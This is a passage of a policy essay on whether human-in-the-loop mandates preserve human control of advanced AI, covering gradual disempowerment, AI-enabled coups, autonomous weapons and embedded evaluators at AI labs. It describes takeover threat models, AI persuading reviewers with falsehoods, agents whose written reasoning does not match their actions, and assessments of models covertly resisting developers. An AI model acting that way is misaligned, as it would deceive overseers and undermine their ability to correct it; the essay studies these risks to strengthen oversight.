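The Dutch agencies needed new laws for their biggest steps, but Bovens and Zouridis found that there was never an explicit debate on the change. Politicians separately approved computer budgets and amended regulations, and nobody asked them whether software should decide who gets a grant. An AI company doesn't need even that much approval to give its agents more of the research. For most of the decisions described here, the public can therefore demand legitimacy only after the fact, and only if the harm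 reaches someone who can recognise it.

An objection made after a decision can still change later ones, as the court's ruling on travel expenses did. It works best when the agency can also repair the harm already done, for instance by paying students what it owed them. An AI company would find that harder, because by the time an outsider objects to a choice its agents made in training, the resulting model may already have helped to build the next one. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators, who could object sooner, but they would be there because the company invited them, not because the public demanded it.

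## What human checkpoints add to control of advanced AI

The last step in the argument is that people who can stop a decision also help keep advanced AI under human control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this. It explains how humans could gradually lose power through many small handovers to AI, even if no AI tries to seize it.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

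Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. People steer these institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because the institutions need them. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, as it has for over a century, and a government that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers can't treat them too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

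The closest thing to a test of these arguments is the *rentier state*, a country whose government relies more on oil or similar income than on taxes. Such governments tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but oil states differ from others in many ways, and all of them still need human police and officials.

The next step in the argument is that AI removes the need for people. Earlier machines took over some tasks and workers moved on to others, but AI may be able to do those other tasks too. A company that keeps strict human oversight would then lose business to rivals that don't, and a state that relies on human officials would fall behind other states. Where institutions already reward something harmful, such as addictive products, AI would pursue the reward more effectively than people do.

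Kulveit and colleagues think that when governments try to correct the economy, they can cause damage elsewhere. For example, if AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone by taxing AI companies, citizens would depend for their income on a state that no longer needs them for revenue. The researchers conclude that people could permanently lose influence over what happens to them, and might not survive.

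A human-in-the-loop mandate restores a little of the lost dependence on people. If an insurer needs a doctor's signature, she can refuse to sign, but the insurer can then get the signature from another doctor. The imaginary insurer with 2.5 million claims a year needed three doctors for six-second reviews and 209 for ten-minute reviews. If each doctor had a 10% chance of refusing an abusive instruction, independently of the others, all three would comply 73% of the time. Among the 209, about 21 would refuse on average. Real review therefore restores more dependence than nominal review, partly because it takes more people.

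Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory oversight among their remedies but expect such limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more value is lost by following a rule, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries without the rule may pull ahead.

How long a human checkpoint can serve as a stopgap depends on the human's role, which might be to catch errors, refuse abusive orders, slow the process down, keep people informed or maintain skills.

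### Catching errors

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack wouldn't begin with so few and correctly reported a false alarm. The system was faster than Petrov, but it didn't take into account how many missiles a real attack would begin with.

A reviewer can catch errors only when all five conditions for a meaningful checkpoint hold, and better AI systems erode three of them: information, time and skill. She can still help if she has information the system lacks, or if an answer is easier to check than to produce, like a completed sudoku. But decisions about patients or research plans are rarely that easy to check, and the system's knowledge will grow each year.

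AI agents are harder to check because their mistakes build on each other. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that run a program with the wrong settings or misreport its output, and then base later steps on the result. A reviewer who sees only the finished work may not notice the errors. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want people to assess an agent while it is running, though that is when people find it hardest to keep up.

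A doubtful reviewer could ask the AI to defend its recommendation, but the AI might then talk her out of her doubts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discuss it by text with an AI or a human, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to research the issues and offered cash bonuses for doing well. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Debaters who then had about eight hours of coaching with the same AI still trailed it by 4.1 points.

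The debaters matched the AI's persuasiveness only when the researchers held it to human speed and length. Without those limits, it replied almost instantly with about 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also couldn't tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up.

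These were paid survey participants discussing politics, with no file to consult and no duty to get the answer right. A reviewer with her own evidence would probably be harder to persuade, like the admissions officers who largely ignored their algorithm's score. In the conversations that the researchers followed up, the AI's effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That fading offers little protection at a checkpoint, because an approval takes effect on the day the reviewer signs.

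The result suggests a safeguard of limiting how much an AI may write in defence of its own recommendation. That would reduce its persuasiveness to that of a champion debater, who is still more persuasive than the people most reviewers face at work.

### Refusing an order

In August 1991 hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to take power, and officers of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament. The coup collapsed within three days. To refuse, the officers had to know what the order was for and have enough authority and incentive to make their refusal effective. They didn't need more technical skill than their commanders.

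When an AI system knows more than the person checking it, her power to refuse an order holds up better than her ability to catch the system's errors, because refusing requires her to judge the order and not the system's calculations. Refusal stops working when the people giving the order no longer need her. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, centres on this problem. They argue that anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could do those people's work. They worry about AI workforces loyal only to a head of state or a company's chief executive, and about AI systems that someone has secretly built to serve their own interests.

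A legal mandate for human checkpoints gives little protection against a person who is already breaking the law. A technical one might do better if weapons or police systems couldn't act until several people who answer to different superiors had agreed. American nuclear missile crews have a similar rule that two officers must act together to launch. That rule protects against a rogue officer but not against a bad order from the top. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for the job, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

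A leader can also hide what an order is for. The Dutch official who reviewed childcare benefit claims didn't know that the risk model counted foreign nationality as a risk factor, so she had no reason to refuse. If software divided a purge into thousands of routine-looking cases, each reviewer would be in the same position.

Davidson and his co-authors also want AI systems to refuse to help with coups. That could replace some of the lost human refusals, but only if no small group can secretly change the systems' instructions.

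### Slowing the process

A checkpoint slows a system as long as the system has to wait for it, even if the human there meets none of the five conditions or is asleep. A very fast system is as easy to delay as a slow one, but its owner loses more from the delay.

Suppose an engineer takes ten eight-hour days to design a part and her manager takes a day to approve it. The approval accounts for 8 of the 88 hours, or 9%. If an AI does the design in one hour, the approval accounts for 8 of the 9 hours, and a competitor without that step finishes nine times as fast. Each improvement in the AI gives the company a stronger reason to drop the approval step, which is the pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe.

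Delay also does little good unless someone uses the time. A losing bidder can contest a contract before work starts, for example, and a regulator can study a new system before hospitals buy it. A compulsory waiting period would give them the same time without a human signature, and would be harder to reduce to a formality because it doesn't depend on a signer paying attention.

### Keeping people informed and skilled

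Someone without the authority to overrule a decision may still learn from it and tell others. To do so, she needs information, time, enough skill to understand what she reads, and protection from punishment for speaking up.

A reviewer's speed matters less when she can read a random sample of agents' records. If one record in a thousand shows an agent doing something alarming, a random sample of 3,000 will include at least one such case with 95% probability, even if there are billions of records. At ten minutes each, that is about 500 hours of reading. Sampling works badly for rare events, since finding a problem that appears once in a million records would take about three million readings for the same probability. It also depends on accurate records, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' written reasoning didn't reflect what had driven their actions.

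Skills fade when people only approve a machine's work. Even earlier, students and employers stop paying for training in work they expect AI to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call *anticipatory disinvestment*. A law that reserves a role for radiologists gives a medical student some reason to become one. To keep her skill once she is trained, she needs time to read some scans herself before she sees the AI's answer.

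A human reviewer only has to be good enough to keep the hospital running if the AI fails or people decide to switch it off, so she can still serve as a backup to a much more capable system. The volume of decisions is a greater obstacle. Three doctors who sign 10,000 claims a day couldn't decide them by hand, however skilled they were.

### Where people want a human, and where control could slip

Public demand is strongest for decisions that affect someone personally. Researchers who study loss of control worry more about areas that few people see. The table compares public demand with these researchers' concerns. It draws on Waldman and Martin for courts, Wang and colleagues for hiring, Bracic and colleagues for medicine, and the Toronto poll for driving. The military figure comes from a 2020 Ipsos survey that the campaign Stop Killer Robots commissioned.

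| Area | Sign of public demand for a human | How people could lose control through it |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | An overseer added 19 points to the legitimacy of parole decisions | Leaders could jail opponents without persuading a judge |
| Hiring | A human added 27 points to the chance that job seekers chose a system | Little from one decision, more if most work stops going to people |
| Medicine | A clinician's presence made patients 18% more likely to choose a visit | Little directly |
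| Driving | 71% chose a human driver at the same price and speed | Little, unless someone takes over a whole fleet |
| AI development | Little sign of any | AI could build successors that nobody has properly checked |
| Cyber operations | Little sign of any | Agents could break into systems and be hard to stop |
| Military use | 61% of people across 28 countries opposed autonomous weapons | Leaders could use force without soldiers' consent |
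| Infrastructure | Little sign of any | People could come to depend on systems they can't switch off |

The mismatch is worse for some ways of losing control than for others. A human in every recruitment office would do almost nothing to prevent a sudden takeover by AI, which would more likely begin somewhere customers don't see, such as an AI company's own research.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary jobs matter because there are so many of them. If so, hiring and medicine matter more than the table suggests, but one reviewer who signs off on work that a thousand colleagues used to do preserves very little of people's economic influence.

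Courts are the clearest example of an area where the public strongly wants a human to decide and where a human also adds control. A human judge who must give reasons in public can block an unlawful arrest. This check matters most against the kind of power grab that Davidson et al. fear, in which a leader captures the state from within.

### Military decisions

War is another area where strong demand and serious risk may coincide, and governments have argued about it for years. Autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without human intervention, are already in use, according to *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC warns that users of such a weapon probably won't know whom or what it will strike, or when and where. The person who launches it would then lack information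 that a human checkpoint needs.

Governments have negotiated in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that the draft text called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". One delegation wanted to ban any system that allowed neither meaningful human control nor the draft's context-appropriate version, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. "Context appropriate" is a looser standard than "meaningful" because each army could decide how much control its context requires, and it may end up requiring as little as the "involvement" in Virginia's law.

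On September 4, 2026, the expert group adopted its final report by consensus. A delegate says in a United Nations transcript that the group agreed on elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the rules would be binding. More than 70 states said they were ready to negotiate from the text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), and 156 had backed a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2025. Campaigners wanted the next step, a review conference scheduled for November 16–20, to open treaty negotiations. The talks' chair had already conceded in March that states would realistically miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement.

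Broad support has therefore produced a text but no rule. Legitimacy demand is also weaker here than the polling suggests, because people struck by an autonomous weapon usually can't vote in the country that launched it, and armies keep their procedures secret. Competitive pressure is strongest here too. A commander who waits for human approval while the enemy's drones don't could lose soldiers, and voters at home may forgive leaving the decision to a machine more readily than they forgive the delay.

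The Geneva text also covers only part of the danger. It is meant to make weapons comply with the laws of war, which protect civilians in armed conflict. A weapon could comply with those laws abroad and still let a government act at home without relying on soldiers who might refuse.

### Critics of the gradual story

Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, objects to Kulveit and colleagues' argument in rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. If AI does all the work, the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and the owners are people. Heads of state and company bosses could ask a truthful AI where things were heading, and they are few enough to strike a deal. He guesses that if AI reliably does what its developers intend, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than either an extreme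 concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

He adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI is aligned, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. The blogger thezvi is much less hopeful in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects people to keep giving AI more power in a vicious cycle even after someone has solved alignment with individual users and developers.

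One of the paper's authors replied to Davidson in a comment, *Also very rough response*, arguing that formal power often stops being real power. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the King has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends it. Similarly, a ministry's AI might serve the ministry and not the minister. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose power quietly and gradually. Charles I was beheaded, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way peacefully because they had seen what happened to those who didn't. The objection seems right about the history, and it makes the example look more like a takeover than a gradual decline. But the most important part of the reply here is that an AI might stop serving the minister, and the objection doesn't explain why she would notice.

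The dispute affects which checkpoints are worth having. If Davidson is right, the valuable ones let soldiers, officials and engineers refuse their own leaders, and a doctor who reviews claims adds little. If he is also right that aligned AI will decide better than people, reviewers who override it will mostly add mistakes, as most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did. The power to refuse or to switch a system off would still be valuable, because people may not be able to tell whether the system is aligned until after they have relied on it.

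### Keeping a legal right in reserve

Checkpoints that do nothing at present may still be worth keeping. A doctor who signs every automated insurance denial still has the legal power to refuse. If the public later turns against these denials, a regulator can order the insurer to give her the files and more time, without first having to establish that a human should be in charge. Albania's Constitutional Court relied on a similar right when it held that AI can't replace a power the law gives to an official.

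Powers that seem purely ceremonial can still be used. By convention, Australia's Governor-General, who represents the British monarch, acts on the prime minister's advice. But in November 1975 the Governor-General, John Kerr, used the office's legal powers to dismiss the prime minister, Gough Whitlam, who had a majority in the lower house. The dismissal took effect because officials accepted Kerr's signature.

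In an agency run by AI, a named official could take back control only if the system obeyed her command, and no wording in a statute ensures that. Engineers would have to build the system to do so, and somebody would have to test it now and then by stopping it.

A nominal human role can also delay attempts to take back control from an AI system, because people who believe a human is in charge may see no need for them. After switching the system off, the official needs staff who can do its work, which an insurer with three signatories doesn't have.

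## Whether AI safety advocates should campaign for human-in-the-loop mandates

AI safety organisations could press legislators for more human-in-the-loop mandates, hoping that even a weak one would preserve a legal right to take decisions back from AI. But they have far less money and staff than the AI companies, so a campaign is worthwhile only if it does more for human control than the same effort spent elsewhere, such as on rules for the companies that build the most advanced systems.

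Most of the debate about human-in-the-loop mandates has taken place outside AI safety. Unions and labour researchers defend the mandates, and much of the criticism comes from scholars who study algorithms in government. AI safety advocates have argued more about whether to ally with the labour movement than about the mandates.

### The case for joining in

Khan calls human-review provisions "a hard-won victory against the pressures of total automation". Unions want them because they fear job losses, but many of the bills originate outside the unions and have the support of professional associations, consumer groups and civil society organisations. In 2026 Washington State passed a law requiring a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. Rhode Island barred AI from replacing a therapist's work, though therapists may still use it for support. Khan finds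 these laws remarkable because companies have lobbied hard against AI regulation of any kind. A safety organisation that campaigned for such mandates would be joining a coalition that can already get them passed.

Campaigning for human-in-the-loop mandates might also gain safety advocates allies for later fights. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* describes a deal in Congress that the policy writers Anton Leicht and Dean Ball urged safety advocates to make in 2025. Congress would regulate the most advanced AI, and in return federal law would override many state AI laws. Leicht expected worries about jobs and children to drown out worries about advanced AI, so he wanted a deal soon, even if it meant abandoning the rest of the coalition against the AI industry. Shakeel Hashim replied in the article that advocates who betrayed their partners would struggle to find new ones, and that they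 would need partners because their own concern was likely to be drowned out.

A broad override in the deal could also have cancelled state laws on human review, such as Washington's. Hashim would have limited the override to the safety of advanced AI, which would probably have left those laws in place.

Hashim's argument is a good reason to sign a union's letter, but it doesn't show that safety advocates should lead the campaign. It also depends on unions supporting safety advocates in return. The Teamsters might testify for outside checks on AI laboratories, but those checks would do little for truck drivers, and Hashim gives no example of a union testifying for them.

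Another argument is that a weak law gives legislators something to strengthen. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, made a similar case about AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. He argued that thorough research on AI risks could take decades, so companies should adopt rough commitments now and keep revising them, much as they release early versions of their products. He suggested that critics worry less about the lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the questions they left open.

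Statutes are much harder to revise than company policies. Human-review rules have also been strengthened in some cases and weakened in others. The EU's Court of Justice broadened the EU rule in the SCHUFA case, and Khan finds that American bills are becoming more detailed, but legislators in Virginia and California removed the strongest requirements from their bills before passing them. A company that has built its procedures around a weak rule also has a reason to fight a stronger one. Karnofsky's reasoning therefore supports a weak mandate mainly when the law includes a way to revise it, such as a regulator who can set standards or a fixed date for legislators to review the evidence and vote again.

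The last argument is that mandates gain time by slowing delegation. They may do so for the workers and customers of the industry they cover, but they would hardly slow AI development itself. If human-review laws covered a tenth of the AI market and cut spending there by a fifth, an AI company would lose 2% of its revenue. If its revenue doubles every year, that would set it back about eleven days.

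### Green's objection

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies legitimise flawed systems. As Wilson and colleagues quote him, such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the harm. On this view a mandate can be worse than none, because an agency that would otherwise have had to defend its algorithm can point to the official who signs off.

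Waldman and Martin's experiments support the second half of Green's argument, since one sentence about an overseer made up for roughly ten extra errors in every hundred decisions. The first half depends more on the setting. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied made the algorithm's decisions worse, but the judge in Dane County improved on them. Wilson and colleagues also cite a review that compared people working with AI to the better of the two working alone. The combination did better on tasks such as creating content but worse on decisions, which are almost entirely what human-review laws cover. However, an agency may not know in advance whether its staff or its software will do better, so it can't always choose the better of the two.

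Whether Green's loophole matters depends on what the agency would do without the mandate. If it would use the algorithm anyway, a reviewer who catches one error in ten helps a few people. But if legislators would have blocked the algorithm and the promise of a human reviewer changes their minds, the mandate is responsible for the nine errors in ten that the reviewer misses. Campaigners rarely know for certain which case applies, but they can ask who else supports the bill. If a software vendor supports a human-review clause that it used to oppose, the clause may be helping to sell the software.

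Relins and Birks think the problem gets worse with general-purpose AI. A tool built to estimate one risk has a known error rate, so the official reviewing it can learn how far to trust it. A chatbot that summarises a case file can leave out a fact without writing anything false, and there's no agreed standard for a correct summary. Their paper, which has not yet been peer reviewed, recommends that British police stop using such systems operationally until there is adequate evidence, and that an independent national body produce that evidence. A mandate for human review could undercut that proposal by giving police forces a reason to use the systems without waiting for the evidence.

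### What a mandate costs

A mandate can also cause deaths where machines are safer than people. More than 5,000 people a year die in American crashes involving large trucks. As a hypothetical example, if driverless trucks carried a tenth of the traffic and had a fifth fewer fatal crashes than trucks with drivers, they would prevent about 100 deaths a year, and a mandate that kept them off the road for five years would lead to about 500 deaths. Companies could still use the software under the mandate if they were willing to pay for a driver as well. Safety advocates who had campaigned for the mandate would deserve some of the blame for any deaths it caused, and AI companies would remind legislators of their role in later debates.

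That is a reason to choose carefully which decisions a mandate covers. No similar objection applies to careful human review of medical treatment denials, where the machine's mistakes also harm people and a patient usually gets care if the reviewer rejects the denial.

Foreign competition matters more for some work than others. A foreign company can't avoid Washington's law by reviewing claims overseas, because the law protects patients in Washington whichever insurer covers them. An exporter of software designs has no such protection against a foreign rival whose engineers don't need to wait for approval. Armies and AI developers face the same problem with more dangerous consequences, and human control matters most in their work. Mandates are therefore easiest to sustain in work such as reviewing insurance claims, where safety advocates need them least.

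Campaigning for human-in-the-loop mandates could also divert the attention of legislators and donors from rules for AI developers, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which account for most of safety advocates' successes in the United States. When the sponsors of those laws, Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, announced in 2025 that they were running for Congress, supporters on the forum LessWrong urged each other to donate, and many said they had given each candidate the maximum of $7,000. Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. People who gave that much because they fear a catastrophe may not give again for a law about claims reviewers.

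The reply is that unions pay for their own campaigning, so a safety organisation can support a bill with a letter and an afternoon's testimony. Supporting a bill is riskier if it is unpopular with governors or independent experts. If the organisation testifies for a weak safety argument, legislators may be less willing to believe a strong one the next year.

Finally, a mandate written to protect jobs may not protect human control. Unions have a reason to want real authority for their members, who would otherwise take the blame for the machine's failures, but some protections encourage reviewers to defer to the machine. Khan describes a California bill, AB 2575, that would shield healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. If the shield covered nurses who followed the system but not those who overrode it, nurses would have an incentive to follow the system. A safety organisation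 could usefully ask for the shield to cover reasonable overrides too.

### Mandates with tests attached

Advocates could also support only mandates that include tests of the human reviewers. American airports already test their screeners. Software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray images they view, and undercover investigators try to carry banned items past them. In 2015 the press reported that investigators had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, even though the law had required screening for years and every checkpoint was fully staffed. The government reassigned the acting head of the screening agency and ordered new training.

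In insurance, a regulator would have to plant the flawed files, and she should also publish the share that each company's reviewers caught. (The 2015 results reached the public only through a leak.)

A minimum review time would do less to show whether reviewers catch anything, but it would still change the insurer's incentives. An insurer that has to pay a doctor for ten minutes per denial, whether or not she reads the file, saves nothing by hurrying her. It might then decide that small claims aren't worth denying, as Cigna once did with nerve tests.

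Published override rates would be most useful for comparing companies. If two insurers use the same software for similar patients, and doctors at the first change 4% of its recommendations while doctors at the second change 0.1%, a regulator would know to investigate the second insurer first. The regulator shouldn't set a target override rate, because a company could meet it by telling its doctors to change decisions at random.

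Protecting reviewers who refuse, as in the Right to Override bill, works better when combined with planted files. A dismissed reviewer would normally have to prove that her employer punished her for overrides rather than poor work. Her record on the regulator's planted files would be independent evidence of how good her overrides were.

These additions would make a bill more expensive for companies and so harder to pass. Legislators weakened California's SB 947 even though it required only an independent investigation. Planted files have one political advantage, because a company that claims its human review is thorough will find it awkward to explain why nobody should test it.

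### Green's alternative

Green proposed moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that any planned human oversight would work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

For a parole board, this would mean first running something like the Dane County trial. If members' decisions with the score were no better than following the score alone, the board couldn't cite their involvement as a safeguard and would have to justify the score on its merits or stop using it.

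The approach would also let people argue about an algorithm while it was still a proposal, whereas now they seldom learn about automated decisions until after they take effect. It suits public agencies better than companies, which need nobody's approval to buy software. But it can become a formality, because an agency could commission a flattering study that few citizens would read. Relins and Birks want a national body with the authority to decide when deployment is responsible, partly because individual police forces can't produce the evidence themselves. Such a body would strengthen Green's proposal.

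### Evaluators inside the AI companies

For AI developers, the nearest equivalent so far is the *embedded evaluator*, an outside researcher who works inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on September 12, 2026 to bring them in, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord in which they pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and that evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on.

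The negotiations were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

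Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* gives some details. OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* both find those agreements much narrower than Altman's promise.

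| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Apollo: whether models covertly resist their developers (four months). Transluce: the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests (six weeks). METR: misbehaviour in one very large training run. Goodfire: the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but without customer data, legally privileged material or, in general, model architecture | Material chosen for each assessment, with no access to the internal messaging system |
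| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with employees who aren't on an approved list |
| Publishing | No veto for Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions that METR may publicly dispute | Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

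OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Thezvi welcomes the agreements as a start but notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That omission matters most for human control, because a company can run excellent tests and ignore the results.

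Apollo Research did secure one safeguard that claims reviewers lack. It may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), so readers can at least learn if OpenAI withholds something. A doctor signing Cigna's denials had no way to tell patients that she hadn't seen their files.

The evaluators' independence varies. METR takes donations and no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it has little need of their money. Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded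 evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports.

Human review also takes time. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell said of METR's team in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He is right that they can't read everything, but working full time, they could read a random sample of 3,000 agent records in about two weeks. That would probably be enough to reveal a problem that occurs in one record in a thousand, though they could easily miss rarer ones.

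Evaluators under such pressure will also delegate. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site at OpenAI and handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The people checking AI companies could therefore end up merely signing off on AI output, as claims reviewers do.

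Even an evaluator with enough time lacks the authority to stop a training run or a release, which is one of the five conditions for a meaningful checkpoint. The terms the companies announced cover what evaluators can see and publish, but don't give them this authority. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners, and their regulator can order it to stop an activity. An evaluator's report has an effect only if somebody with such power acts on it.

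California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over safety, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, so a campaign could instead ask for a law that makes the evaluators permanent, lets a public body choose them, and allows that body to delay a training run when the evaluators find a serious problem.

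### Safety cases before large training runs

A law of that kind would need a standard for deciding which training runs go ahead. It could use the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil already write safety cases. OpenAI says that its embedded assessments complement its own, and Transluce will see some of the documents. A law could require developers to submit a safety case before any training run above a certain size and wait for a reviewer to accept it, which would create a human checkpoint that a publication right does not.

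Safety cases can be hollow too. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. A 2009 review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, had treated the work largely as paperwork, and had missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

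AI developers have less evidence to work with than the Nimrod's engineers had. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that test results reveal much about a model's behavior outside the settings in which researchers tested it. A strict reviewer might therefore reject every safety case for a large training run, and a lenient one might accept any that looked professional. Karnofsky's approach would be to start with a modest standard and raise it on a published schedule. People who think a single failure could be catastrophic will find that too slow, and would rather have a strict reviewer delay the runs until the evidence improves. The disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is in the next few runs, which evaluators can't yet estimate.

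A law letting someone outside an AI company stop a dangerous project would have no union behind it, and the public hardly thinks about training runs. Its supporters could still compare it to something patients already want, a doctor who can refuse to sign off on a decision. That comparison might help people understand the case for the law. Nobody seems to have tested how well it works, and a survey experiment could do so cheaply.

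### Judging a new bill

The arguments above turn on facts that a campaigner can look up or estimate for any particular bill.

| Question about the bill | A campaign would tend to help control if | It would tend to harm control if |
|---|---|---|
| What happens without it? | The company or agency would automate the decision anyway | The promise of a human reviewer is what makes an unsafe system acceptable |
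| What follows a refusal? | The decision stops unless someone gives reasons for overruling the reviewer | Another reviewer signs instead |
| Who checks the reviewers? | An outside body plants errors and publishes the results | The company reports on itself |
| What does the human add? | She catches errors, or could refuse an abusive order | The machine is safer, and nobody's power over others is at stake |
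| Can rivals avoid the rule? | It covers everyone serving the same customers | The work moves to places without the rule |
| Can the rule change? | A regulator can raise the standard as AI improves | The law fixes a weak standard or cancels stricter ones |
| What does the campaign cost? | A letter or a day's testimony | A year's work that would have gone to rules for AI developers |

If a bill fails on the first question because it would make people accept a dangerous system they would otherwise have blocked, safety advocates should oppose it even if it does well on the others. If it passes, the answer to the last question determines how much they should do to support it.

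Washington's law requiring a physician to review medical denials is a fairly good mandate. Insurers were already automating these decisions, a physician can catch errors, and every insurer serving the patients it covers has to comply. But physicians could sign off on denials without reading the files. A safety organisation could reasonably have put up to a few days into supporting the law and asking for checks that slip files with known errors into the physicians' caseload.

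The case for campaigning for the Colorado truck bill is weaker. A driver in the cab might catch some errors, but she wouldn't stop anyone from seizing power, and the software may turn out to drive more safely than she does. The Teamsters were already campaigning hard for the bill, so a safety organisation would have added little beyond its endorsement.

A bill requiring an outside reviewer's approval before a very large training run would do well on most rows of the table but badly on competition, since a developer in another country could carry on. Its supporters would have to explain how they would handle this, perhaps by applying the rule to every company that sells AI in the country, wherever it trains its models. That would still leave out a developer that trains abroad and never sells to the public, such as one working only for a foreign army.
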